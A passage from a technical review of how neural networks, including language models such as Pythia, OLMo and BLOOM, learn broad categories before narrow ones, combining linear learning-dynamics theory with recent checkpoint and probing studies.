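Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits such a table into patterns. Each pattern links a set of items, or a contrast between items, to the properties that go with it. The pattern's *singular value*, σ, measures how much of the table it accounts for. Here, the pattern shared by all four items has a singular value of 2.65, the contrast between animals and plants has 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose have 1 each.

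The network learns each pattern separately. If a is the strength that a pattern has reached so far, it grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a(σ − a) / τ

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow while a is close to zero, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches σ. From a tiny initial strength ε, the whole process takes

t = (τ/σ) ln(σ/ε)

The logarithm varies little between patterns, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/σ. If the network learns a pattern with a singular value of 4 at time T, it learns one with a value of 2 at about 2T and one with a value of 1 at about 4T. The logarithm narrows these gaps slightly, so with ε at 0.001, the exact times for the last two are 1.83T and 3.33T.

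These stages depend on having two matrices. In a network with only one, all patterns reach the same proportion of their final strength at the same time.

The theory also gives the distances that a perturbation test would measure. In the middle layer, an item's position along each pattern is proportional to √a, so canary and salmon stay in the same place until the network learns the pattern that separates them. For the example above, treating the stages as completely separate:

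| The network has learned | Distance from canary to salmon | Distance from canary to oak | Output for "salmon flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Also animals versus plants | 0 | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| Also the two finer contrasts | 1.41 | 1.65 | 0 |

In the second stage, the network is completely over-invariant to a change from canary to salmon, because it gives the same output for both. Its output for "can fly" has also risen for salmon, because half of the animals fly and the network does not yet distinguish among them. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary errors illusory correlations and compare them with young children's belief that worms have bones.

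### Where strength and breadth come apart

The mathematics assumes that the network is linear, starts from small random weights and learns slowly enough to train on many examples before its weights change much. Linearity may be the least important of these assumptions, since in earlier simulations a non-linear network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

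The theory also assumes that inputs are almost uncorrelated, as did an earlier version of the mathematics in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). This seriously limits how well it applies to perturbation tests, which use inputs that are nearly the same. In the example, "canary" and "salmon" are arbitrary labels, as different from each other as "canary" and "oak". Recordings of "ball" and "gall" are similar from the start, so the theory's learning times do not apply to them directly.

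Even in the theory, a broad category comes first only if it is a stronger pattern than the narrower ones. People usually learn the name "bird" more easily than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues show that a network can also favour this middle level if birds, fish and the other groups at that level are different enough from each other.

A network may also never learn a narrow category. For a category of K₀ items that tend to share K_f features, among N₀ items and N_f features in all, they define its coherence as

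C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f)

where p is how often the features occur within the category and q is how often they occur elsewhere. The network learns nothing of the category if C is 1 or less. Suppose that there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and that the part in square brackets equals 1. A category of 40 items with 40 shared features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 of each, the coherence is 0.71, and the network cannot learn the category.

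### From properties to the next word

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied this theory to language models. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context, and records whether the word ever follows that context in the training text. After centring each column on zero, they split the table into patterns as before. They show that the k-th pattern appears at a time

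Tₖ ∝ 1/σₖ

The proof covers training that minimises squared error, but language models normally minimise cross-entropy. It also lets the vector for each context take any value, instead of requiring a network to compute it from the words. The description of the final vectors assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, and real models usually have far fewer.

They also trained a small two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that lives in water is", followed by a suitable plant or animal. After 20 passes through the data, it could distinguish contexts that called for any animal from those that called for any plant. It learned narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water, mostly between passes 40 and 200.

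Another of their experiments suggests that frequency alone can produce such an order. Two of its four unrelated classes occurred in many contexts, and the other two occurred in only one each. The model separated the common classes by step 13, began to recognise the rare ones by step 30 and told the rare ones apart by step 55. None contained another, so the order had nothing to do with breadth. A model may learn "animal" before "trout" partly because more sentences are about animals than about trout.

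In more natural text, most single patterns had no clear meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine five to seven of them to find recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs or months. Narrower groups needed more patterns than broad ones, which fits the theory. But because a category combines several patterns, it does not have one singular value from which to calculate its learning time.

### The order in language models

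In some experiments with more training steps, models learn broad categories before narrow ones, as expected. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer trained on an artificial grammar with three levels of categories had learned the broadest level by step 24,000, the middle level by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that GPT-2 small first treated words according to their general class, and only later according to how each word behaves.

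In other models, many categories appear at nearly the same time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes probes for 35 categories of words in Pythia-160M, a language model with published checkpoints. All 35 became detectable between steps 128 and 1,000, 19 at step 256. This does not refute the theory, because the model learns quickly relative to the checkpoint spacing in this period, and differences in timing could fall between checkpoints.

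The apparent timing also depends on the measurement. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compares words' vectors at each checkpoint with their final values, and puts the start of semantic learning in Pythia well after a billion training tokens. Pythia processes about two million tokens per step, so step 256 comes after only about half a billion. A probe can therefore detect a category long before its words' vectors have settled.

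### One set of features for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several checkpoints from a single list of features. If x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, then

f = σ₊(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

where σ₊ sets negative numbers to zero. A feature has the same activity f at every checkpoint but can have a different direction in each. Separate autoencoders would give each checkpoint its own features, which researchers would then have to match.

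Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. To find the features that help a model make verbs agree with their subjects, they used BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. After "The women", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%.

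To measure a feature's effect at each checkpoint, they estimated how setting it to zero would change

m = log P(wrong word) − log P(right word)

They then divided the size of each effect by the total across the checkpoints. The table shows the resulting shares for five features in Pythia.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
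| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Development here seems to go from narrow to broad. Features for particular words and word pieces became less important, and features for grammatical classes became more important. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for one language gave way to features shared by several, though mainly among languages that use the Latin alphabet.

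This apparent reversal of progressive differentiation may not contradict the theory, because the two results measure different things. The theory concerns which items a network can tell apart, whereas Bayazit and colleagues ranked features by how much they help with one grammatical task. A model may solve that task word by word before it finds a general rule. A common word such as "woman" may also be a stronger pattern in the data than a rarer grammatical class. Finally, feature splitting may have hidden a general concept behind several narrow ones. A probe for plural nouns at each checkpoint would help show whether the general class was already present when the word-specific features mattered most.

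Bayazit and colleagues warn that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret and that their labels are partly subjective. Their estimates of each feature's effect are also approximate. The clearest result, which does not depend on the labels, is that Pythia kept changing how it solved the task after it could already solve it well. Its accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, yet many of the most important features had most of their effect at only one of the last two checkpoints.

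### Repeated pressure on the same concept

According to the theory, each pattern has a single period of rapid learning, because 2a(σ − a) peaks only once, when a is half of σ. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this in real models by measuring how strongly the training objective acts on a concept at each checkpoint.

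They first trained a probe for the concept and took the k directions that it uses. They then computed the gradient g, which shows how a small change to the activation would affect the model's error in predicting the next token. The share of the gradient that lies along the probe's directions is

π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

where U contains those directions and the sums run over many positions in a text. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions would on average have a share of k/d. Wang and colleagues express the excess in doublings:

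engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

*Concept Energy* is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for a control, in which a probe learns random labels for the same words. For example, 10 directions out of 1,000 should have a share of 1%. If the concept's directions have 8% and the control's have 2%, their engagements are 3 and 1, so the Concept Energy is 2.

Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, including word frequency, parts of speech and types of name, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Concept Energy first peaked before the probe improved fastest for 11 of the concepts in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B. These counts fall to eight and seven if the highest peak is used instead of the first, and to four in each model if the energy is dated by the point at which half the total has accumulated.

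Concept Energy peaked more than once in about 45% of concept-layer pairs. The training objective seemed to affect some concepts again after the probe could already detect them well. Wang and colleagues suggest that some concepts may need continual reinforcement, or that models learn them at several points in training.

The second possibility is compatible with the theory. The probe for parts of speech uses 15 directions, and if these contain patterns of different strengths, the model should learn the patterns one after another. Concept Energy is also based on a share, so it can rise merely because the model's error has become less sensitive to everything else. Measuring it separately for each direction would help separate these explanations. Several peaks in a single direction, even in the unnormalised gradient, would be harder to reconcile with the theory.

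### Human categories and typical members

A model that learns broad categories early may still organise their members differently from people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared over 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They grouped each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured the agreement between the two with an index that is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groups. In the best layers, the index was about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60, as high as models about a hundred times larger.

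The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether a model's vector for "bird" was closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

This shows that the models' similarities rank the members of a category differently than people do. A model could do this and still distinguish the members, for example by placing "robin" and "penguin" far apart but "penguin" closer to "bird". The method may also miss typicality that a model represents in another way. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position along the direction that separates its category from others, such as birds from fish, and the vector for the word "bird" need not lie at the typical end of that direction.

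To see how the categories arose, Shani and colleagues examined 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then improved slowly. Over the next 400,000 steps, the layer with the best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23. The researchers interpret this as a fast phase in which concepts form, followed by a slow one in which the model comes to represent them more efficiently.

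They conclude that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. Their evidence is a score that combines the number and size of the groups with how widely each group's members are spread. The models' clusters score better than human categories. But the clustering method is designed to keep that spread small in the model's own embedding space, and human categories were not formed in that space, so the comparison favours the models from the start.

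A smaller study suggests that a model can fail to separate two subtly different classes at all. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) divided the average distance between two classes of sentences by the average distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, the ratio was 1.41 for computer science and Shakespeare, 1.36 for information security and the theory of computation, and 1.01 for hateful tweets and other tweets about the 2020 US election. A probe might still have separated the tweets. The study covers only finished models, so it also cannot show whether the distinction was just slow to develop.

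### Eight labels instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that training with coarser labels made models match human judgements of similarity better than training with finer ones. Finer labels may therefore not be the remedy if models fall short of people on fine distinctions.

Researchers took CLIP's embeddings of the photographs in ImageNet and found the directions along which they varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along the first direction gave two classes, and splitting them along the next two as well gave eight. The researchers then trained networks from scratch to predict these labels, and compared them with networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories.

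The human data came from 4.7 million trials in which people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Other researchers had used these trials to derive the similarity of every pair among 1,854 objects. The network trained on eight classes matched these similarities better than the one trained on 1,000 and every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP. It agreed more closely with people for 82% of the objects. Networks trained on coarse labels with only about 1% of the training images still did better than the network trained on all the images with 1,000 labels.

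Because CLIP, which supplied the labels, had itself learned from detailed captions, Mehta and Bonner also created eight classes by hand, based on whether an object is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. These did slightly worse than CLIP's classes but better than the 1,000 categories. Coarse labels based on raw pixels, however, gave poor agreement with brain activity. The advantage of coarse labels also appeared in three newer types of network.

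However, the result concerns overall similarity, which broad groups strongly influence. If the 1,854 objects fell into ten groups of equal size, about 90% of pairs would combine objects from different groups. A network could score well by separating animals from vehicles, even if it placed different breeds of dog too close together. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognising fine categories must require further learning. Their experiment therefore shows that finer labels need not make a representation more human-like, but it does not show that a network trained on eight labels has high specificity.

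Training on coarse labels is also different from stopping training early. When Mehta and Bonner kept only the strongest components of the 1,000-class network's representations, these did not match the brain data the way the coarsely trained network did. Early checkpoints of the 1,000-class network would be a closer comparison because, if the theory holds, the network should by then have learned the broad distinctions but few of the fine ones.

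### Using a training history to predict a perturbation test

A training history is most useful for predicting which distinctions an unfinished model will miss. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that models from four families acquire skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Skills that combine simpler ones usually appear after their components. The researchers could also use the models' internal representations of other tasks to predict much of how performance on some new combined tasks would develop, without testing the models on those tasks. The order in one model may therefore indicate where another will be over-invariant early in training, although these tasks did not involve small edits to an input.

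It is harder to predict how far an edit will move a finished model's representation. In the linear theory, a pattern's singular value determines both when the network learns it and how much it finally contributes to distance, so distinctions learned early should also end up larger. But real models can keep changing after a probe has stopped improving, and information can move to another layer, as it did in OLMo-7B and in the speech model HuBERT. The boundaries between stable regions also sharpen during training, so the effect of the same edit on the output can change.

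When a distinction appears during training also depends on how it is measured. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues' probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, but the model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs improved fastest around step 1,400. Someone who relied on the probe would expect the model to choose verbs correctly much earlier than it did.

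Of the studies of real models described here, those by Bayazit and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues come closest to repeating a perturbation test during training, since both used BLiMP's minimal pairs at several checkpoints. But they used the pairs as a discrimination task, scoring whether the model preferred the grammatical version. They did not compare how far a small edit and a matched control each moved the model's representation. Shani and colleagues and Mehta and Bonner compared whole categories or objects instead of slightly altered inputs.

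The missing test would be easy to add to the published Pythia checkpoints. A researcher could change "The woman near the door" to "The women near the door", use "The girl near the door" as the control, and compute at each checkpoint

R = d(woman, women) / d(woman, girl)

where the distances are between the representations of the last word, "door", from which the model predicts the verb. If the training history is a good guide, R should rise around step 300 in the layers where the probe works best. The same ratio, calculated from the probabilities of "is" and "are", should rise closer to step 1,400.
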